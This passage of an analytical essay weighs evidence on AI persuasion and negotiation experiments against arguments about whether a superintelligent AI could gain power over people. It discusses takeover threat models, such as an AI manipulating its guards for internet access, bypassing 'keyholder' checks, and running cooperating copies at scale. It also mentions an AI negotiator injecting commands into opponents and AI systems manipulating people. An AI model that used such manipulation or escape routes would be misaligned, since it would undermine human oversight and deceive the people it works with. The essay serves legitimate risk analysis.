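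During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the improvement in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to match the length and speed of their messages. It normally wrote 294 words per message within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the restriction, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the estimated difference in persuasion between it and the debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion.

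An AI limited to human writing speed is about as persuasive as a trained champion, and the rest of its advantage comes from the volume of text it can produce. Whether that ability counts as intelligence depends partly on the definition. Mental tests reward people for recalling relevant facts quickly, among other things, but no person can write 300 sensible words in a second.

Nobody tested the persuaders' IQ, but the experiment allows a rough estimate of how much human intelligence would matter. After removing chance, Hackenburg and colleagues put the standard deviation of persuasiveness within a group of human persuaders at about 0.7 points. If intelligence correlated .3 with this skill, one extra standard deviation of IQ would add 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.2 points. The published figures imply a larger spread of about 2 points among the tournament's best performers, which would make the gain 0.6 points.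 Both gains are well below the 1.6 points from a tenfold increase in computing power. People may differ too little in how persuasive they are in short written conversations for intelligence to matter much.

### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured the actions of 14,779 British adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. After a chat of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign a real petition with their name and email address. The chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

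The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the two effects correlated at only .05, though with so few versions the true correlation could be as high as .5. Telling the AI to give information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but ranked last of eight strategies for getting signatures, while a mixture of all the strategies ranked first. One likely reason for the difference between the two effects is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

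AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in the last of the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. All these actions required little of people, so the results may not carry over to votes or large gifts.

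Most of the change in opinions fades. When the researchers contacted listeners again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

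There is little evidence on whether repeated contact over a longer relationship sustains the effect or, as in the quiz, makes people more wary. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports on a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which a swindler wins someone's trust before asking for money. Participants trusted a chatbot more than a human and were more likely to do what it asked.

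Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the models' success in experiments has not shown up in the real world, even though any campaign or intelligence agency can use them. The main obstacle is probably getting people's attention. The listeners in the 2026 experiments were paid volunteers who typically chatted for 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that long. The lack of visible cases is also weak evidence that such persuasion isn't happening, because a successful covert operation would be hard to spot.

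### Negotiation between AI agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job. The researchers used another language model to score how much each set of instructions emphasized warmth and dominance.

Warm agents earned more points than cold ones in the negotiations over several issues because they reached a deal more often. Among completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. The best all-round agent was told to work out its priorities, its limits and the other side's likely aims before it began. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating joint value and the 93rd for claiming value for itself. Another agent claimed even more value by slipping commands into its messages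 that made opponents reveal their positions, but opponents gave it some of the worst ratings in the competition.

All of these agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions, not capability. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied capability. The company set up a marketplace for the belongings of 69 employees, where Claude agents did all the bargaining. In two of its four runs, each employee had an equal chance of getting the company's strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought for $2.45 less; the average price was about $20. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, though an effect as small as those in the competition would be hard to detect in so few deals.

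The employees hardly noticed the difference, and they rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger versions of the same model, Alibaba's Qwen, got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. In the experiments with people, by contrast, intelligence barely improved a negotiator's own result. This may be because a small model and a large one probably differ in ability much more than two business students do.

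When negotiators can increase the total value of a deal, the results look more like those for humans. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models bargained over supply contracts. The strongest group achieved 98.9% of the possible joint value, the middle group 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%. How the two sides divided that value depended more on which company made the model and how patient the agents were.

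A model can also bargain better without being more persuasive. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 bargained better than Grok 4.20, and both did far better than GPT-4o-mini. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers removed the other side's written messages and left only its offers, so the stronger models seem to do better mainly because they handle the numbers well. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), even advanced models made elementary mistakes, sometimes accepting deals that lost them money or bargaining on when no profitable deal existed.

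### Model size, benchmark scores and *g*

Model size is a poor counterpart to *g*. Parameters and computing power are inputs, more like brain size or years of schooling than a test score. They also have a true zero, which IQ lacks, so a model can have ten times another's computing power but a person can't have ten times another's IQ. We therefore can't convert a tenfold increase into IQ points or apply the 1.6 points of persuasion to people.

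Average scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are closer to IQ because they summarize performance on many different tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, reports a strong positive correlation between general capability and success at persuading people. But small models sometimes fail to write a coherent paragraph, which is rare among adults who volunteer as persuaders. A correlation across such a wide range of models may be a poor guide to differences among the best ones, where post-training matters more. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, though they were thought to be the same size.

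It is also unclear whether models have one general talent for influence. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) warns that two persuasion tests can give similar results merely because both reflect general capability. It also cites an experiment that measured how often six models manipulated others in six settings. The models' rankings in different settings had an average correlation of only .055, so a model that manipulated often in one setting was hardly more likely to do so in another. In people, by contrast, scores on different mental tests are nearly always positively correlated.

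### Why each step adds so little

A gain of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power is small, but the computing power behind the models in the 2025 conversations varied by a factor of about 64,000, or 4.8 tenfold steps. Across that range, the gain is about 4.8 × 1.6 = 7.7 points, close to the AI's lead over ordinary survey workers a year later. The 2024 data on single messages showed no sign that the gain per step was shrinking.

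The effects look small partly because of how they are measured. A person who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 10 points. In the 2026 experiments, the AI moved listeners who started out fairly opposed 8.7 points more than people did, and those who started out fairly favourable 3.7 points more. The effect is larger when measured by how many listeners changed sides. Of those who opposed the position at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

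In the 2024 experiment, messages about veterans' healthcare also changed opinions much more than messages about affirmative action, and larger models had a greater advantage on veterans' healthcare. Even an excellent new message adds less when people have heard the arguments for years.

The tightest limit on persuasion by information is probably how much people can read and remember. The AI gained 4.2 points when it went from 12 claims per conversation to 37. Persuasion in these data rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so another 4.2 points would take another threefold increase, to about 114 claims. The AI already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. Most people would need about 25 minutes to read three times as many, and few would remember much of it. A more capable model could avoid this limit by choosing better claims instead of adding more, but the experiments have not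 tested how much that would help.

Listeners also react to who they think is speaking. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), all participants chatted with a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI saw little point in trying to change its mind, so they argued back less, and it persuaded them more. A system's influence can therefore vary without any change in its abilities.

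## Whether the human evidence undercuts the inference to powerful AI

People draw opposite conclusions about powerful AI from how humans influence each other. The human data give fair support to the critics' claim that brilliant people don't have much more power than anyone else, but we can't infer from them what happens far outside the human range.

### The two arguments

The argument for a very influential machine has three premises:

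1. Charm, rhetoric, planning and every other way of influencing people depend on processes in the brain.
2. A machine could carry out equivalent processes much better than any human.
3. Better processing brings more influence, even far above the human level.

Therefore, such a machine could have much more influence over people than any human has.

The argument against it also has three:

1. More intelligent people have only modestly more influence than others.
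2. A machine's main advantage over people would lie in what intelligence tests measure.
3. The relation between intelligence and influence among people also holds across the much larger gap between people and machines.

Therefore, a far more intelligent machine would have only modestly more influence than people have.

### Intelligence as everything the brain does

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the first argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that could help a machine take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A machine could use social manipulation to win supporters, talk its guards into giving it internet access, or get a government to adopt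 a policy. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined skill of the rest of civilization, so beating the best human debaters would not be enough.

Bostrom doesn't assume that the machine starts out persuasive. A machine that is good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacks. Bostrom also considers IQ a poor guide to what such a machine could do, because IQ scores are informative only when we know how they relate to practical results. A machine with an IQ of 6,455 might be good only at test questions, so we wouldn't know from its score whether it could run a company.

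Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2007 essay that people underrate intelligence because the word makes them think of chess masters and professors. Early humans had no claws, armour or tools, and their descendants reached the Moon. When people ask where an AI would get money, Yudkowsky answers that the first humans had none either, and invented it. *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, repeats the essay's point that charisma comes from the brain. In the book, "intelligence" means whatever separates humans from mice, including an orator's ability to move a crowd.

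If intelligence includes charisma, then it obviously brings influence, and no correlation between IQ and leadership could show otherwise. But such a broad definition makes it harder to tell whether AI is becoming more intelligent, because a model can get better at programming without becoming more charismatic.

Patel (2026) makes this objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Patel argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel thinks AI can be power-seeking, but argues that companies currently make it smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at such tasks is only weakly related to power.

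Patel guesses that extreme power may correlate more with height than with abstract intelligence. But in the Swedish records, heads of large companies stood out more in cognitive ability than in height, which suggests the guess is wrong, at least for business.

### Barak and Edelman on leaders

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman gave a detailed version of the opposing argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but doubt that it would take control, because its opponents would be people with AI tools of their own. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other with AI in every job. They argue that an AI engineer might be far better than a human one, but that an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage.

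Their main reason is that the distant future is hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error has grown a thousandfold. That takes ten doublings, or about 20 days. A forecaster who starts with measurements a thousand times more accurate gains only about another 20 days. If business and politics work like this, an enormous advantage in analysis would make long-term plans only slightly better.

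However, a leader can often do well without long forecasts by checking results every week and changing course. One reader of the essay also pointed out that a human chief executive can read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, whereas a machine could study all of a company's data and notice patterns that the reports leave out. Barak and Edelman would give that work to AI tools with short-term goals. The reader replied that the human would then either benefit from knowing more or merely approve what the tools had worked out, and that in the first case a machine in the top job would benefit further.

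Barak and Edelman also use the Swedish data. They expect AI's main advantage to be processing a lot of information quickly, a skill that IQ roughly measures in people. If that skill were the key to leading companies and countries, they argue, leaders would score in the top 0.1% on such tests, about three standard deviations above average, but the Swedish leaders score well below that.

Barak and Edelman's comparison of leaders with the top 0.1% in intelligence is a very strict test. The Swedish records contain 148 heads of large companies among 1.3 million men, so these men should average about 3.9 SDs above the mean in the underlying tendency to get such a job. For their cognitive scores to average 3 SDs above the mean, roughly the threshold for the top 0.1%, intelligence would have to correlate about .76 with that tendency. Even a correlation of .50 would give them an average IQ of only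 about 129. The comparison shows that leadership depends on much more than intelligence, but leaders could fall far short of the top 0.1% even if intelligence mattered a great deal. Their actual scores imply a correlation of about .27, which is better evidence that the effect of intelligence is modest.

Barak and Edelman discuss social manipulation more briefly. They observe that being much more intelligent than a dog or a child doesn't help much in persuading the dog to give up a bone or the child to give up a toy. A reader answered that people are still better at persuading a dog than another dog would be, because they can distract it or offer it something it likes more.

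The dog example is also a poor model of persuading adults. Skill at arguing is useless on a dog because it can't follow an argument, but adults sometimes change their minds when they hear new facts. People also have enormous power over dogs without persuading them of anything, because people control what dogs eat and where they can go.

### Grace on money, allies and knowledge

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, looks for gaps throughout the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. She agrees that intelligence helps people gain power but points out that money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty do too. AI systems may lack all of these, and they could remain weak despite being clever if people don't trust them, pay them or let them own property.

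The bomb project of the Second World War illustrates the value of standing. The physicist Leó Szilárd wanted President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, so he persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt. Szilárd and Wigner understood the physics, but they needed Einstein's fame to get attention.

Grace gives several reasons to think that cognitive ability is not a large factor in human success. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Many people who get rich or famous through their minds, such as comedians and songwriters, do so by displaying their ability rather than by using it to make better decisions. Grace acknowledges that most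 of these are casual observations. Mensa's lack of influence is especially poor evidence, because Mensa is a social club that has never tried to seize power.

Grace also disputes the comparison with other species, since elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a related objection to Bostrom from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis argued that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable increase in power. A superintelligent machine might then be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

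Grace argues that people are powerful mostly because they share what they learn and accumulate it over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Barak and Edelman similarly say that Newton had an advantage over Archimedes because he lived later, not because he was smarter.

This explains why humans are powerful today, but it gives only limited reassurance about AI. Unlike a Stone Age genius, an AI system starts with much of humanity's written knowledge, and Grace expects AI to be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. Grace argues mainly that one system slightly smarter than a person should not be able to match what a whole society achieves. The Manhattan Project, for example, took about 100,000 people several years, and even a mathematician as brilliant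 as John von Neumann could not have done it quickly alone.

### Whether intelligence beats a head start

Grace knows of no good reason to expect greater intelligence to eventually outweigh someone else's larger share of money and allies. Whether it does depends on how much intelligence speeds up the growth of power. *Intelligence as privilege escalation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that power usually grows in proportion to the power someone already has, as an investment does.

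Suppose David starts with 100 times as much wealth as Charlotte and earns 5% a year. If Charlotte is more intelligent but also earns 5%, David stays 100 times richer. If she earns 10%, David's lead shrinks by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year, and she catches up after ln(100)/ln(1.10/1.05), or about 99 years. If she doubles her wealth every year, she catches up in about seven years. Human careers are too short for a small advantage in growth to overcome a large head start, which may be one reason that the most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent. A machine would not have to retire, but its opponents could also use the extra time to react.

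The same post calls much of human power "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move a fortune because the bank recognizes their signature, and a president can give orders because officials accept their authority. Intelligence helps mainly when someone finds a way around these checks, as a hacker does. The post notes that large jumps in power of this kind are rare or unknown among individual people, but considers them possible for a sufficiently intelligent machine.

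### How wide the human range is

A common reply to the critics is that differences in intelligence among people are small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that this gap would be more like the one between a beetle and an average person than the one between an average person and a scientific genius. If so, studies of people cover too narrow a range of intelligence to show how much it matters.

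Grace answers with chess. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, while the gap between an amateur and someone making random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. The Elo formula converts a gap of *D* points into the stronger player's expected share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A chess player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score 91% of the points in their games. With a gap of 2,000, the weaker player should score about one point in 100,000 games. People therefore differ enormously at chess, even compared with the gap between amateurs and random play. Computers also took about four decades to go from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

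The history of chess since then supports the other side, because programs have gone far beyond even the wide range of human skill. Barak and Edelman themselves note that the best human players now have no chance against software on an ordinary laptop. For some years, a person and a program together could beat a program playing alone, but major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended, presumably because the person no longer contributed anything.

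We can't infer from chess how much room there is for improvement in persuasion or politics. Grace calls this "headroom" and points out that noughts and crosses has none, because people already play it perfectly. In a contest, both sides may also improve, as when advertisements get better but customers become more sceptical. Chess ratings partly reflect practice, so a wide range of ratings doesn't show that people differ widely in general intelligence.

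### Extending the line to 10 SDs

If the human range is narrow, one could estimate a machine's leadership by assuming that the human relation between intelligence and leadership continues in a straight line. The higher of the two estimates in the 2004 meta-analysis is a correlation of .27. When both measures are in SDs, the slope of the line equals the correlation, so a machine 10 SDs above the human average in intelligence, with an IQ of 250, would be 2.7 SDs above average in leadership.

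That prediction sounds modest. About 1 person in 290 is at least 2.7 SDs above average, so a city of a million people would have more than 3,000 people who matched or exceeded the machine. But the prediction depends heavily on the slope:

| Assumed correlation | Predicted leadership score | People who score at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1.0 SD | 1 in 6 |
| .21 | 2.1 SDs | 1 in 56 |
| .27 | 2.7 SDs | 1 in 290 |
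| .50 | 5.0 SDs | 1 in 3.5 million |

Using a correlation of .27 instead of .21 makes the machine's predicted score about five times as rare, though the choice hardly matters when comparing two people picked at random. With the 1986 estimate of .50, the machine's predicted score would make it a better leader than almost anyone alive.

The shape of the relation matters even more. The next table shows the leadership scores, in SDs, that three invented curves predict for a person *x* SDs above average intelligence. One curve levels off (tanh(0.27*x*)), one is straight (0.27*x*), and one gets steeper (sinh(0.27*x*)).

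| Relation | IQ 115 | IQ 130 | IQ 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Straight line | 0.27 | 0.54 | 2.7 |
| Gets steeper | 0.27 | 0.57 | 7.4 |

The three curves are almost identical across the IQ range where most people fall. At an IQ of 130, the curve that levels off is only 0.05 SDs below the straight line. Researchers would need about 3,300 people with that IQ to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if they knew the straight line exactly. But at an IQ of 250, one curve predicts a leader whom one person in six could match, and another predicts a leader far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

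A plateau or decline in influence among highly intelligent people would not show that the same is true of powerful AI. Managers with IQs above 120 may get lower ratings because their staff can't follow them or because of how companies promote people, and neither reason necessarily applies to an AI. Influence might also start rising again at levels of ability above the human range.

An IQ of 250 has no clear meaning, because IQ scores only rank people. It would be 10 standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 10²³ would reach on a normal curve. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so no test could be calibrated that high. Leadership scores are also relative, so a score 2.7 standard deviations above average describes a person's position among human leaders, not how much control they have over other people.

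Finally, the line describes differences between people, not what happens when someone becomes more intelligent. If part of the correlation comes from educated parents or from employers who require a degree, making a machine more intelligent would not give it that part of the benefit.

### Social skills that IQ tests leave out

Another reply to the critics is that IQ tests miss many of the mental skills that make people influential. Reading faces and timing jokes are mental skills, but they correlate only weakly with test scores. A machine that surpassed people in all mental skills would surpass them in these too, so the weak correlation between IQ and leadership would underestimate its influence.

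Barak and Edelman accept that intelligence is more than IQ, but argue that AI's advantage would still lie mainly in processing information quickly, the part of intelligence that IQ approximates. This is a prediction about AI, so studies of people can't confirm it.

The persuasion experiments with language models partly support the prediction, because the models' lead over elite debaters apparently came from producing more claims. But this advantage in processing information did give them more influence over opinions, at least in written conversations with paid volunteers. A large advantage in speed therefore made a machine more persuasive, even though IQ is only weakly related to influence among people.

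In a related reply to Patel's essay, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that human societies divide the necessary skills among different people. A physicist may understand a technology but know little about politics, while a president has authority but knows little about what physics makes possible. A machine trained on the right data could combine the physicist's understanding with the politician's social sense. If influence depends on having several skills at once, this combination could matter more than a high score on any one of them.

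If three skills are unrelated and one person in 100 is excellent at each, only one person in a million is excellent at all three. The best scientist in a country will probably have ordinary social skills, because so few people are exceptional at both. Developers could train a single model in all three, but different tests of manipulation in language models agree only weakly, which suggests that progress in one skill may not carry over to the others.

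### Selection and career choice

Readers of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that few leaders would have extremely high IQs even if extra intelligence always helped. A successful chief executive also needs charm, luck and emotional perception. Exceptionally intelligent people are rare, and most of them have no more charm or luck than others, so boards mostly choose people who are fairly good at everything. This account fits the Swedish data, in which top scorers were much more likely than average men to run a large company.

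This reply is important for AI because engineers don't have to choose from a fixed population. A board that insists on an IQ of 145 must give up most of the charming candidates, but an engineer can improve a model's reasoning without making it less charming. The inference to powerful AI therefore depends on how much extra intelligence adds to influence when everything else stays the same, which the slope of the line roughly estimates and the average IQ of leaders doesn't.

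Barak and Edelman partly answer the suggestion that able people prefer other careers. In the Swedish figures they cite, heads of companies with at least 250 employees earned about 1.9 million kronor a year, three times as much as doctors, though their average scores were lower. They find it implausible that companies with so much money at stake would fail to hire more intelligent chief executives if doing so would improve their results.

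High pay is weaker evidence than it seems. A bright student may sensibly choose medicine over aiming for the top job, because very few people who aim for that job get it, whereas most people who qualify as doctors can work as doctors. Boards may also misjudge candidates, since people are poor judges of each other's intelligence. Selection can therefore hide an effect of intelligence, but showing that more intelligent leaders would make a large difference requires other evidence.

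### A machine that adapts to its audience

Very intelligent people may lose followers by talking over their heads, but a machine could write differently for each listener. Simonton's model of leadership has a peak only because people can't understand anyone more than one SD above them. Without this limit, the influence of a leader *z* SDs above the group's average is

Φ(*z*) − [1 − Φ(*z*)] = 2Φ(*z*) − 1,

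where Φ(*z*) is the share of the group below the leader. This is 68% for a leader one SD above average, 95% at two SDs and 99.7% at three. Making every listener understand would remove the penalty for high intelligence, but beyond three SDs there would be almost nothing left to gain, because nearly everyone would already follow.

One AI system could also speak to millions of people separately, whereas a politician has to give everyone in the hall the same speech. In experiments so far, tailoring arguments to each person has made them very little more persuasive. Better tailoring might add more, but this result makes it doubtful that style is the main limit on how persuasive humans or machines can be.

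### Speed, copies and trial at scale

A machine no more intelligent than a person could also gain influence by doing more. A canvasser who held 14-minute conversations for eight hours without a break would have about 34 a day. A system running 100,000 copies around the clock could have about 10 million a day. If both changed the minds of the same share of the people they talked to, the system would change about 300,000 times as many, provided enough people were willing to talk to it.

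Scale also makes it easier to learn what works. Suppose one version of an appeal wins over 10% of listeners and another 10.5%. A campaign would need about 58,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The single canvasser would need more than nine years of daily work, but the 100,000 copies could finish in half an hour. The copies could test thousands of small changes and keep the ones that help, even without an explanation of why they work.

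Copies may cooperate better than people, too. Bostrom notes that human conspirators have to worry about members who defect, take bribes or try to seize control for themselves, and that a system whose parts all share its goals would not have this problem. Patel likewise expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary ways, and doubts that one AI would outthink everybody. This route to power differs from the one in the human studies, which compare individuals.

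Patel supports the group view with work by the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to a country's success, because intelligent people benefit those around them. If so, the correlations for individuals understate what a large group of intelligent systems could do. But the comparison between countries is weak evidence for this, because wealth also improves schooling and health, which raise test scores.

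People's attention is one obvious limit, because a system can copy itself a million times without increasing the number of people who can listen. Opponents can use copies too. Barak and Edelman expect people with AI tools to secure computers, detect misinformation and monitor other AI systems. In that case, a machine's advantage would depend on how much better it was than these tools, not than an unaided person.

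Grace adds that it matters how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of that thinking serves their own goals. Systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. Between those extremes, a lot depends on who gets the proceeds of the systems' work. If companies own the systems and keep what they earn, the companies gain power, but the systems may not.

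### Which premises the evidence supports

The human evidence bears mainly on the premise that more intelligent people have only modestly more influence. It supports that premise for leadership and bargaining, but less strongly for persuasion itself, where there are hardly any direct tests. The evidence also undermines the simple opposing argument that a superintelligent machine would rule because geniuses do.

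The human data do not support the premise that the relation between cognitive ability and influence found among people also holds for machines far more capable than any person. To reach the critics' conclusion from these data, we would have to know how ability relates to influence at levels no person has reached. The opposite premise, that better thinking keeps bringing more influence, has the same problem. Human achievements since the Stone Age show what many people can do by accumulating knowledge over thousands of years, not how much control one very intelligent agent could gain over others.

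The premises about what machines will be good at should be tested on machines. The persuasion experiments are evidence against a ceiling on AI persuasion at the level of the best human persuaders, but they involved short conversations in which nobody was competing for power. More informative experiments would give AI systems of different ability the same money, access and reputation, and have them compete for weeks against people who had AI tools and good reason to resist. Repeating the experiments with unequal resources would show how large a disadvantage in resources intelligence can overcome.

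Someone can reject the inference to an all-powerful machine and still think AI is dangerous. Barak and Edelman worry about people using AI for war and manipulation. Grace thinks it is reasonable to worry that AI could end humanity, though not overwhelmingly likely that it will. She doubts that intelligence is an overwhelming advantage, but she imagines AI systems so persuasive that there is a constant risk of people willingly handing them power. *Cruxes in Katja Grace’s Counterarguments*, which responds to her objections one by one, starts from the view that superhuman AI probably could overpower humanity.
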